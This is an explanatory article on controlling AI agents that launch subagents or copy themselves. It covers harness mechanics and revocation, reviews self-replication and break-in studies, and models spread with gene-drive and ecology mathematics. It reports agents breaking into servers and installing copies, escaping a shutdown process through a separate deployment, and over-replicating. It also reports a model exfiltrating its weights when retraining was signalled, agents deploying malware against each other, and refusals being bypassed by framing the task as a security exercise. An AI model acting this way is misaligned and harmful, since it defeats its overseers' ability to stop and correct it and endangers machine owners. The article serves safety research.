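# Controlling AI agents that create and launch their own subagents

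## What does it mean for an AI agent to launch another agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop so that it can use software tools as well as answer questions. Agents search the web, edit files and run programs for a person or an organisation. Many can also start other agents and give each one part of the job. The launching agent is the parent, and the agent it launches is its child, or subagent. A child may launch its own children, and the first agent and all its descendants form a family. In experiments, some agents have also installed working copies of themselves on other computers.

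### The parts of an agent

A language model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, carries out the actions that the text requests. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a set of written instructions and sends them to the model. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command that runs a test. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns an answer. The text the model receives each time is its context, which has a limited size.

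An AI agent launches another agent through an ordinary tool call. The harness receives the call and starts a second loop with its own context. The harness is therefore a natural place to limit launches, because the model can't start an agent without it.

An agent also needs a sandbox and credentials. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where the agent runs code and edits files, and it limits what the agent can reach. A credential is a digital token or key that proves what the agent may do, such as read a company's code repository. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted service for long-running agents, explains why the two should be kept separate. Its engineers first put the harness, the credentials and the model's working files in a single container. A prompt injection (a hostile instruction hidden in material the model reads) could then expose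 the tokens just by getting the model to read its own environment. An attacker who obtained them could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic then moved the tokens out of the model's reach. Many of them are now in a vault outside the sandbox, and a separate program fetches the right one when the model calls an outside service, so the model can use the service without access to the token.

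### One launch, step by step

*Subagent Delegation*, from the AI company Nous Research, describes how an agent in the company's Hermes Agent system launches a child agent. The parent calls a tool named `delegate_task` and fills in two fields, a goal and some context. "Fix the error" is a useless goal because the child has never seen the error. A usable call names the file, the line, the likely cause and the project's location.

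The harness then opens a new conversation for the child. The child cannot see the parent's conversation with the user, but it does receive any project instruction files. It inherits the parent's API key, the credential that gives access to the model, and the parent's tools, except that it cannot question the user, write to shared memory, send messages on other platforms or schedule later work. By default, it also cannot launch children of its own.

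The child now runs its own loop in its own terminal session, for at most 250 turns unless the user changes the setting. In an interactive session, the parent and the user can keep talking while the child runs. The harness logs the child's tool calls and their results, and the parent can list its running children, send one a correction or stop it. A child has no overall time limit, but the harness interrupts it if it shows no sign of progress for 450 seconds, or 1,200 seconds during a tool call.

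When the child finishes, it writes a summary, and only that summary enters the parent's context. The parent therefore relies on the child's account of what it did unless it reads the log, which Hermes deletes after about a week. The harness kills any program the child left running, unless the child formally handed it over, and reports this to the parent directly. If Hermes crashes while a child is working, the child does not resume, and the harness records the outcome as "unknown" because it cannot determine what the child had already done to the outside world.

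A subagent that has finished its task or been stopped can sometimes start again. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a finished subagent can keep its full history and start again when its parent sends it a message, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The parent can restart a subagent it stopped in the same way. If a person stopped the subagent, the harness refuses the parent's message until the person resumes the subagent.

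### Why developers want subagents

The most obvious reason to launch subagents is speed. A parent agent can split a job into independent parts and run them at the same time. OpenAI gives the example of a code review with separate subagents for security risks, test gaps and maintainability.

A less obvious and perhaps more important reason to launch a subagent is to keep the parent's context uncluttered. A long task fills that context with test logs, search results and abandoned ideas, and OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that a session can become less reliable as useful information gets buried under this material. A subagent can keep much of it out of the parent's context, for example by running a whole test suite and returning only the tests that failed.

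Subagents can also specialise. Claude Code includes one named Explore, which can search code but has no tools for changing it, so its narrow role limits what can go wrong. Developers can also choose a model to suit each role. Nous Research suggests a strong model for planning and cheap ones for the workers, because the workers usually use most of the tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

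Each subagent uses models and tools separately, so a job with several subagents costs more than a similar job with one agent. Agents also don't always launch subagents for the reasons developers intend. In Nous Research's benchmark runs, agents on one-off tasks mostly launched subagents to check the parent agent's work, and each of these subagents had to reread the project from the beginning. Hermes now allows two subagents by default for such tasks.

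An agent can launch subagents without the user asking for them. Anthropic lets Claude decide when to delegate, based on a short description of each available subagent. In ChatGPT's highest setting, Ultra, the model may delegate without being asked, while at lower settings OpenAI advises users to ask explicitly if they want parallel work. A user can therefore launch several agents with an ordinary request and find out only from the display or the bill.

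### Subagents, persistent agents and replicas

"An agent launched by an agent" covers three situations that call for different controls.

The Hermes child above is a short-lived subagent inside its parent's harness. The harness records every such child, so the user can see the whole tree as it runs, including the cost of each branch and the files it has touched. The user can stop a single child or a child together with everything beneath it, and one stop command ends all of a session's background children and their descendants. Closing the desktop window does not stop any of them. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) sets out a formal model in which an agent may by default terminate its direct children and the first agent may terminate any member of the family. The paper presents this as the intended policy and also analyses a case in which a subagent could terminate its sibling.

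A persistent agent has its own workflow and outlives the task that led to its launch. For work that must survive the end of a session, Nous Research points users to a scheduler that starts a separate agent run. Interrupting the parent does not interrupt that run. This is intended, but it means that the stop command in the original conversation no longer stops everything that conversation started. Someone has to know that the schedule exists and cancel it there. Anthropic's hosted service stores the record of a session outside the harness, so that after a crash a new harness can read the record and continue from the last event. This makes agents robust, but killing the running process does not necessarily end the agent. The operator of the service can see the session and close it, but a parent that finished its work last week cannot be relied on to do so. An orphan agent is one that still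 runs after its parent has gone, or after the person it served has left or withdrawn consent.

A replica is a copy of an agent on another machine, able to run without the original. It consists of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a harness and instructions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an agent creating a replica from start to finish. The agent broke into a machine through a flaw in a web application, extracted credentials, and set up a server there to run the model, with a copy of its harness and prompt. The replica could then repeat the process against a new target.

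Such a copy may not appear in any display in the original harness, and switching off the original does not affect it. Cancelling an account with a model provider does not stop it either, because the weights run on the captured hardware. An agent that copied only its harness and instructions, and kept calling a hosted model, would be easier to stop because the provider could cancel its key. That leaves the owner of each machine, who can switch it off but may not know there is a reason to. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, consider replicas on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes, and expect them to be hard to shut down because they have no central point to switch off.

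### How the numbers grow

Suppose that every agent launches five children and that this goes on for three generations. The family then has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 members. In general, with $b$ children per agent and $g$ generations, the total is

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^g = \frac{b^{g+1}-1}{b-1} \quad (b > 1).$$

In the example, the youngest generation makes up 125 of the 156 agents, or about four in five. Each of these is three launches away from the agent that a person instructed. A fourth generation would bring the total to 781.

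Developers set widely different limits on this growth. OpenAI's *Subagents* lists Codex's defaults as six open agent threads and one level of children. Hermes also defaults to one level, with up to ten children at a time, but users can raise both numbers without a ceiling. Nous Research warns that three levels with three children per agent can produce 27 agents at the bottom of the tree and 40 in total, and names cost as the practical limit. In mid-2026, Claude Code had a fixed limit of five levels below the main conversation. If every agent above the bottom level launched five children, there would be 3,906 agents in total. Most tasks need only a handful of subagents, but large runs do happen. Nous Research, for example, tuned one of its settings by replaying a run of 1,393 agents.

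### Accountability, containment and revocation

Accountability concerns who answers for what a member of the family does. A delegation chain links a person to the agent that finally acts. It is the sequence of grants by which each agent received its authority from the one before. A technical record of that chain does not settle who is accountable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. Their definition of an AI agent expressly includes agents created by other agents and copies that agents make of themselves.

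Containment concerns which files, machines, accounts and people the agents can affect, and whether the limits on the first agent also apply to its descendants. A well-built sandbox around the parent is of little use if the parent can start a child outside it.

Revocation means withdrawing an agent's permission so that other systems refuse its later actions. Cascade revocation extends this to all of the agent's descendants. Without it, a person who withdraws the first agent's permission in the family of 156 may leave the other 155 with working credentials. The replica is again the hardest case. Revoking its credentials shuts it out of the services that check them, but the copy keeps running because it doesn't need permission to use a machine it has already taken over.

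Biologists have worked on a comparable problem with gene drives, genetic elements that pass to more than the usual half of offspring and so can spread through a population. Their proposed safeguards include daisy-chain drives, which split the element into parts so that its spread dies out; reversal drives, which are released later to overwrite or disable the first drive; and staged field trials. Comparing controls on agents with these safeguards can expose weaknesses by raising questions such as what exactly makes the spread stop, or what a second release would leave behind. But a safeguard that worked in mosquitoes would be no evidence that its counterpart works for agents, because a gene drive depends on organisms mating and passing on genes, whereas an agent copies itself through software and may try another route when the first one fails.

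## How well can AI agents copy themselves, and do they do it unasked?

Researchers test separately whether an agent can copy itself when told to (its capability) and whether it tries to without being told (its propensity). A result on one is weak evidence about the other, since an agent may be able to copy itself easily but never try unprompted, or try often and fail. If someone wants to release a self-copying agent, only capability matters, because that person can tell it to copy itself. For agents that companies run on ordinary jobs, propensity matters too.

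### The first tests

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the first prominent claim that AI agents could copy themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two agents, one built on Meta's Llama and one on Alibaba's Qwen, had done so without human help. Over ten trials, the Llama agent succeeded in 50% and the Qwen agent in 90%, according to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* (2025). The same group then tested 32 systems, and 11 succeeded, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). These agents already had access to the machine that received the copy, so they did not have to break in.

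RepliBench, a benchmark from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has separate tasks for obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing a copy on other computers and keeping it running, so no agent had to carry out the whole sequence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, with a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked.

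*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), an evidence review, rates the 2025 Fudan study as "weakly plausible" evidence of autonomous replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. No agent in either study kept replicating unaided through realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection. The review bases its verdict on these two studies, and researchers have since run more demanding tests.

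### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade Research, made the agent break into a machine before it could copy anything. Each of the main runs used two containers on an isolated network, one for the agent and one for a target running a web application with a weakness in it. A prompt told the agent to do everything from the break-in to the working copy. A run counted as a success if the model on the target answered requests, whether or not the copy then did anything else. The researchers carried out more than 1,000 runs, varying the wording of the prompt, the target and the set-up. These are the results for the first target:

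| Model behind the agent | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
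| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so its 33% success rate drops to 15% when all runs are counted. Excluding refusals makes sense in a capability test, because an agent that refuses might still have been able to do the job. But refusals are not a dependable safeguard. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, and the researchers could get past their refusals by presenting the task as a security exercise. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safety training.

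The researchers gave the Claude and GPT agents the files of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install instead of their own weights, which sit on company servers that the agents cannot reach. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well a strong agent can break into a machine and get some model working there. What the resulting copy could do next would depend on Qwen, which scored 19% on the same target. The Qwen agents copied their own weights, so their figures measure self-replication in the strict sense.

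Progress within each model family was fast. The rate rose from 6% for Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% in seven months.

### The handover to a subagent

In the Qwen runs, the first agent broke into the target and then launched a subagent with a fresh context to do the copying. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest drop in successful runs came at this handover. Of the 47 runs the model did not refuse, the first agent gained full control of the target in 30 (64%), but a subagent started in only 15 and found the model files in only 12 (26%). Nine ended with a working copy.

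The smaller and newer Qwen3.6-27B barely had this problem. It gained full control in 28 runs, and its subagent copied the weights in 27 of them. Eleven of those runs then failed when the copied model did not start. Since the weak handover did not affect every model, it would be unwise to rely on it to limit self-copying. The handover also complicates the comparison in the table, because the Claude and GPT agents did the whole job without one.

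The first agent started the subagent by running the harness program a second time, in the background, with an ordinary command. A limit on how many children a harness may launch through its own delegation tool would probably not have applied.

### A chain of four machines

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, copied its own weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working.

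This was a single demonstration, so it has no success rate, but repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B give some idea of one. Excluding refusals, 9% of attempts to get from the first target to the second succeeded, as did 6% of attempts to get from the second to a third. In most of these runs, the researchers' software started the agent at each new stage. Whether copies could multiply at rates like these depends on how many attempts each copy makes.

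### How easy was the test?

The targets were easy. Each had one planted weakness that was simple to exploit and none of the defences of a well-run server, such as a web application firewall or intrusion detection. The application also stored login details in a place where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt named the target, which had the expensive graphics processors the model needed. Outside a laboratory, an agent would first have to find such a machine. Air and colleagues did not test this step, which they think is probably the main obstacle. The agents were also explicitly told to copy themselves, so the results don't show whether they would do so unasked.

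Outside experts reacted calmly. One, quoted in Page's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considered the threat probably less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords, but a warning of where such threats are heading. That seems fair. The percentages would be lower on defended networks, perhaps much lower. But most of the objections concern the break-in, and agents are getting better at break-ins too, which matters more the harder real ones are.

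In June 2026, Luo, Dai and colleagues, in a team also led from Fudan, tested whether agents could break into servers running software with real flaws (*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*). They built 300 target servers around 30 publicly known flaws. Each server ran one flawed service beside one or three sound ones, and the agent received only the server's address. The 19 models gained control in 10.7% to 69.3% of attempts, and more capable models generally did better. The strongest models failed mainly because their tools were inadequate or they used them badly, rather than because they reasoned poorly. The evaluation ended once the agent controlled one server, so it did not test copying. Using real flaws addresses the complaint that researchers had invented the weaknesses, but the servers again had no active defences.

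### Where newer models stand

The latest replication study, by Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic (October 2026), looked at cheap household devices rather than servers. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). In one test, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials (Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026). The devices accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound.

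The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records a more basic objection from critics, that the experiments did not show self-replication at all because the model in control ran somewhere else. The objection matters because programs that depend on a model elsewhere are easier to stop than true replicas.

Models small enough for these devices cannot yet reliably copy themselves. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026), explains that models of up to 30 billion parameters, or weights, can do many of the steps singly but still make mistakes when linking them. If small models keep improving at their past pace, they will reach the required level by the end of 2026. In Palisade's chain, however, a 27-billion-parameter model did link all the steps. The difference is probably due to hardware, because Palisade's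 agent moved between servers with powerful processors, whereas an agent on a television box has to get a model running on a machine never meant for one. It would also be slow. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 43 minutes for a 1,000-token reply.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a working hybrid of agent and conventional malware that they built. The worm runs open-weight models on the machines it takes over and devises a separate attack for each new target.

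Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are no longer their makers' strongest models, so the best current agents are more likely to beat Palisade's 81% on the same targets than to fall short of it. None of these tests required an agent to find defended machines on the open internet, break in, install its own weights and stay hidden. Zhou and Freeman write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### Copying without an instruction

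In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves unasked. They gave the agents a job in which making copies was a sensible step, but the instructions never mentioned it. The agents ran on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by software that can start and stop copies of a program on command. The study covers 21 models, counting a model twice if the researchers ran it both with and without explicit reasoning. Each had ten trials in each of two settings.

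In the first setting, the agent was a service receiving more requests than it could handle. Its instructions were to bring its workload back to a healthy level. Adding copies was the normal remedy, and three instances were enough. The main measure was the Overuse Rate, the share of trials in which the agent created more replicas than the task required:

$$\text{Overuse Rate} = \frac{\text{number of trials with } n > r}{\text{total number of trials}}$$

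Here $n$ is the number of replicas the agent created in a trial, and $r$ is the number it needed. An agent that created more replicas than it needed in three out of ten trials has an Overuse Rate of 30%.

Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated successfully in all ten trials. Qwen-2.5-72b made too many copies in every trial, 66 in total, for an Overuse Rate of 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly two copies per trial, 20 in total, for an Overuse Rate of 0%. A test that measured only successful replication would have scored the two agents the same.

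Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. In the first setting, 14 of the 21 agents overshot at least once, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials. The instructions also never told the agents that three instances were enough, and an engineer with an overloaded service might well add five to be safe. The behaviour looks more like poor judgement about when to stop than a drive to replicate, and an ordinary quota on the cluster would have contained it. The agents had no such quota. Zhang and colleagues gave them direct control of the cluster, as they argue individual developers and small teams often do.

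### When the agent's own service is under threat

In the second setting, the agent was instructed to keep its service available while an automated process gradually shut down the service's instances. Adding instances to the existing deployment (the group of copies that the cluster manages together) did not help, because the process kept removing them. The solution, which the researchers call an escape, was to create a separate deployment that the process could not reach.

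The contrast between the two models reversed. Claude Sonnet 4 now had an Overuse Rate of 90% and escaped in 40% of trials, while Qwen-2.5-72b had a rate of 0% and never escaped. Qwen still made copies in 80% of trials but put them in the deployment that was being emptied, so its 0% rate is hardly evidence of restraint. An agent's behaviour under one kind of pressure is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under another, which is a problem for any approval process based on a single test.

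The agent's instructions made continuous service its mission, and the scoring treated escape as the correct answer, so the set-up does not support reading this behavior as a survival instinct. The agent was doing what its task called for, though it did too much of it.

A variation on the first setting comes closer to testing whether agents will disobey. The researchers told four agents that they were not permitted to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and the replication rate of o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 90% of trials to 20%. Qwen3-32b, with reasoning switched off, still replicated in 90%. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still replicating in every trial. When the researchers added that failure would lead to the agent's shutdown, o4-mini's rate rose from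 20% to 30%. That is a difference of one trial in ten, which is too small to establish that the threat had any effect.

Having models write out their reasoning before acting seemed to reduce overuse. In the first setting, Qwen3-8b's overuse rate was 50% with reasoning and 70% without, and Qwen3-32b's was 80% with reasoning and 100% without. Each difference is two trials out of ten and could easily be chance, but one reasoning record suggests a plausible mechanism. After Qwen3-8b went from one instance to two, the workload was still too high. Its reasoning included the possibility that the new copy was not ready yet, and it checked before adding more. Without reasoning, the same model could go straight to five instances. In the second setting, the paper's tables are inconsistent about which version of Qwen3-32b had the higher rate.

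All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. For the closed models, a "replica" was only a copy of the agent program and its settings, and it still called the provider's model.

### Other evidence on propensity

According to Air and colleagues, UK AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models do attempt it when researchers give them a particular reason to. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training.

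Agents can also release self-replicating programs without copying themselves. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, to move a shared program to a different programming language. Their objectives conflicted, and the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The malware contained no copy of Claude, so a monitor that checks for transfers of model weights would have missed it.

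## What decides whether copies spread or die out?

Copies tend to spread if each one makes, on average, more than one further copy before it disappears, and they die out if the average is below one. Biologists have worked this out in detail for gene drives, including cases where this simple rule is not enough.

### How a homing drive copies itself

Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome and pass one to each offspring. A gene on only one of the two chromosomes therefore reaches about half the offspring. If it neither helps nor harms its carriers, its share of the population stays roughly constant. A homing drive reaches more than half because it copies itself from one chromosome to the other.

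The drive contains the instructions for CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. When an animal inherits the drive from only one parent, CRISPR cuts the chromosome that lacks it, either in the cells that will become eggs or sperm or in the early embryo. The cell often repairs the break by copying the matching stretch of the other chromosome, including the drive. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so every offspring that comes from such a cell inherits it (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018, *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*).

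Let $q$ be the drive's frequency, meaning the share of chromosomes that carry it. Let $c$ be the conversion rate, the probability that an ordinary chromosome paired with a drive becomes a drive chromosome too. If animals mate at random, a fraction $2q(1-q)$ of them inherit one chromosome of each kind, and these animals pass the drive to $(1+c)/2$ of their offspring. Animals with two drive chromosomes pass it to all of theirs. If the drive costs its carriers nothing, its frequency in the next generation is

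$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)\cdot\frac{1+c}{2} = q + c\,q(1-q).$$

With a starting frequency of 1% and a conversion rate of 0.9, ten generations look like this:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive frequency | 1% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 12.2% | 21.9% | 37.3% | 58.4% | 80.2% | 94.5% | 99.2% |

While the drive is rare, it nearly doubles each generation, because almost every drive chromosome is paired with one it can convert. Its spread slows later because few ordinary chromosomes are left. Without the drive's copying step, the gene would still be at about 1% in generation ten.

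### Cost, resistance and thresholds

Most drives are likely to harm their carriers a little. If carriers leave $f$ times as many offspring as other animals, a rare drive grows by a factor of about $f(1+c)$ per generation, so it spreads if

$$f(1+c) > 1.$$

A drive with a conversion rate of 0.9 can therefore spread even if it cuts its carriers' offspring by 47%, and one with a rate of 0.5 can spread even if it cuts them by almost a third. The drives that laboratories had reported by 2018 typically had rates between 0.37 and 0.99.

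Resistance is a bigger obstacle. Sometimes the cell repairs the cut without using the other chromosome and leaves a small mutation. CRISPR can no longer target the altered sequence, so that chromosome is resistant, and offspring that inherit it are too. Some wild animals already have such mutations. If the drive reduces its carriers' survival or reproduction, resistant chromosomes eventually displace it, and some articles had suggested that resistance might therefore protect wild populations from an accidental release.

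Noble and colleagues tested this idea in simulations. In a population of 500 animals, with a conversion rate of 0.5 and a 10% cost to carriers, releasing ten animals nearly guaranteed an invasion. Resistance eventually pushed the drive out, but only after it had peaked at about 35% on average. To keep the average peak below 10%, more than half of the population's chromosomes had to be resistant from the start. An earlier survey of flour beetles had found average resistance of about 10%. In another simulation, with five linked populations of 100 animals each, one migrant every two generations virtually guaranteed that the drive reached a second population.

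These results come from a model, and the figure of ten animals varies by species because chance plays a larger part where a few parents produce many of the surviving young. By the model's scaling formula, it would take about 33 malaria mosquitoes to match ten animals in the basic simulation. The results apply only to drives that alter a population. A drive designed to shrink a population might eliminate its local carriers before any of them reached a neighbouring population.

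Spread beyond the target area matters most when people want a local effect. New Zealand announced in 2016 that it would eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and was reportedly considering using gene drives. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warned that self-propagating drives could spread accidentally and pointed to newer designs that might do better.

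One such approach is a drive that spreads only above a threshold frequency. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) modelled several in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*. A toxin-antidote drive disables an essential gene and carries a working replacement, so offspring that inherit the disabled gene without the replacement die. These deaths remove competing versions of the gene. But while the drive is rare, there may be too few deaths to offset the harm it does to its carriers, and it dies out. A large release can start above the threshold, while a few animals that wander into the next valley start below it. *Harnessing Wolbachia cytoplasmic incompatibility alleles for confined gene drive* explores another confined design, based on genes from a bacterium that lives inside insects.

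### The same arithmetic for replicas

Suppose that each replica makes $n$ attempts to copy itself and that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. On average it leaves

$$R = n \cdot p$$

further copies, and the line tends to grow only if $R$ exceeds 1. This is the counterpart of the drive's $f(1+c)$.

In Palisade's tests, 6% of attempts to spread from a second machine to a third succeeded. At that rate, a replica needs 17 attempts to bring $R$ above 1. At 33%, the rate for GPT-5.4 on the first target, it needs four. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because both percentages come from easy laboratory targets.

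A line of replicas can die out by chance even when $R$ is above 1. If the attempts are independent, a line that starts from one replica has about a 45% chance of dying out when each replica makes four attempts, each with a 33% chance of success. With 17 attempts at 6%, $R$ is only 1.02 and the chance of dying out is about 96%. Starting with more replicas lowers this risk, as it does for gene drives. With ten starting replicas and four attempts per replica at 33%, the chance that every line dies out is only about 3 in 10,000.

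The number of attempts depends on how long a replica runs before somebody stops it, so defenders can influence $n$ as well as $p$. Palisade's chain of four machines took a little under an hour per machine. If every attempt took an hour and each replica made one attempt at a time, removing replicas within 16 hours would keep $R$ below 1 at a success rate of 6%. At 33%, defenders would have only three hours, so a higher success rate alone leaves them less time to respond.

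### When larger groups succeed more often

The formula $R = n \cdot p$ assumes that each replica works alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, examine what happens if agents work together and larger groups succeed more often. They count active AI systems that can help add more systems. A controller and its internal subagents count as one system if they act together as one, so a family of 156 agents might count as a single system.

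Their starting point is a population of $N$ units that work independently. In each interval of length $\tau$, every unit makes one attempt to add others. An attempt succeeds with probability $q$ (here a success rate, not the frequency of a drive) and then adds $\kappa$ units on average, while a fraction $\mu$ of existing units disappears. The population changes at the rate

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu),$$

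so it grows only if $q$ exceeds $\mu/\kappa$. The size of the population makes no difference to whether it grows, because doubling it doubles both additions and losses.

In the second version, all units work on one shared attempt per interval. The probability of success, $p(N)$, now rises with the number of units, because the chance of failure shrinks:

$$1-p(N) = (1-p_0)\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\beta}.$$

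Here $p_0$ is the success rate that testers measured with $N_0$ agents, and $\beta$ describes how much extra agents help. The form of the equation comes from treating the attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions, which a larger group can explore more deeply. Growth still requires a success rate above $\mu/\kappa$, but a population can now reach it by becoming larger. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $\mu/\kappa$ and solving for $N$ gives the threshold:

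$$N^{*} = N_0\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and measures a success rate of 10%. Growth requires 20%, so this population shrinks. With $\beta = 0.035$, each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but a population of more than 463 would still grow, even though its individual agents are no more capable.

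The exact threshold means little because it changes so much with $\beta$. To check that their equation was plausible, Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's published results for one, four and sixteen agents on a test of exploiting software flaws. The fitted $\beta$ was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example, those two values give thresholds of about 1,780 and about 88 agents. Each fit also uses only three data points, from a test in which agents did not try to add anything to a population.

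How well agents coordinate matters too. These are the results when Crawley and Tanaka vary that assumption and leave the rest of the example unchanged:

| How useful work changes with the number of agents | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| In proportion | above 463 |
| More slowly than the number of agents | above 1,714 |
| Levels off because of a bottleneck | above 550 |
| Falls again once the group is too large | between 761 and 2,610 |

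Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that a successful joint attempt adds units in proportion to the existing population, as if one discovery let every agent bring in another. If each success instead added a fixed number, losses would eventually overtake additions and the growth would stop. The model also leaves out scarcity and assumes that a population of thousands is no easier to detect than one of sixteen. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge both simplifications and call their work a toy theory.

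It takes little directly from gene drive research. One sentence notes that biologists have studied thresholds as a way to contain gene-edited species, and cites four papers, including the one by Noble and colleagues and an earlier one co-written by Tanaka. The main idea comes from ecology, where a population shows a strong Allee effect if it declines below a certain size and grows above it. The same mathematics describes threshold drives, where the threshold is a safety feature because small leaks die out. For agents, though, a threshold is a reason to distrust small tests, since copies that die out in small numbers may spread in larger ones.

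Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and re-estimate the threshold for every new AI model. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on security tasks cover at most sixteen agents. Crawley and Tanaka's model does not establish that any present population is near a threshold, but this gap would make it hard to know whether one is.

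### Growth that tests of a single line miss

In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) looks for cases where every agent or line passes a safety check but the population still exceeds a limit. Each case is a small mathematical example with numbers chosen to make the point, so the cases show what can happen but not how likely it is.

In one of them, authorised agents multiply and occasionally produce an unauthorised copy. Monitoring removes these copies quickly enough that each leaves fewer than one successor, so every escaped line dies out. If $H_t$ is the number of authorised agents in generation $t$, $U_t$ the number of unauthorised ones, $b$ the average number of successors an unauthorised agent leaves and $e$ the number of escapes per authorised agent, then

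$$U_{t+1} = bU_t + eH_t.$$

Suppose the authorised population grows by 10% per generation, one in a hundred of its members produces an escape, and $b$ is 0.5. The escaped population settles at about 1.7% of the authorised one and grows along with it, without limit. Stopping this growth therefore requires limiting new escapes from the authorised population as well as keeping $R$ below 1 for escaped copies.

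Two lines can also help each other survive. One might supply stolen credentials and the other computing capacity. In Cadotte's example, either line alone shrinks by a quarter per generation, but each reproduces faster when the other is common. If both start at a size of 1, in arbitrary units, their total rises from 2 to about 128 in 15 generations. A line that starts at 1 on its own falls to 0.013 over the same period. This example also has a threshold. Both lines die out if they each start at 0.49, but grow if they each start at 0.51. In a simulation of individual agents, with 256 in each line, neither line grew alone in any of 32 runs, but both grew in all 32 runs when they were together and could help each other.

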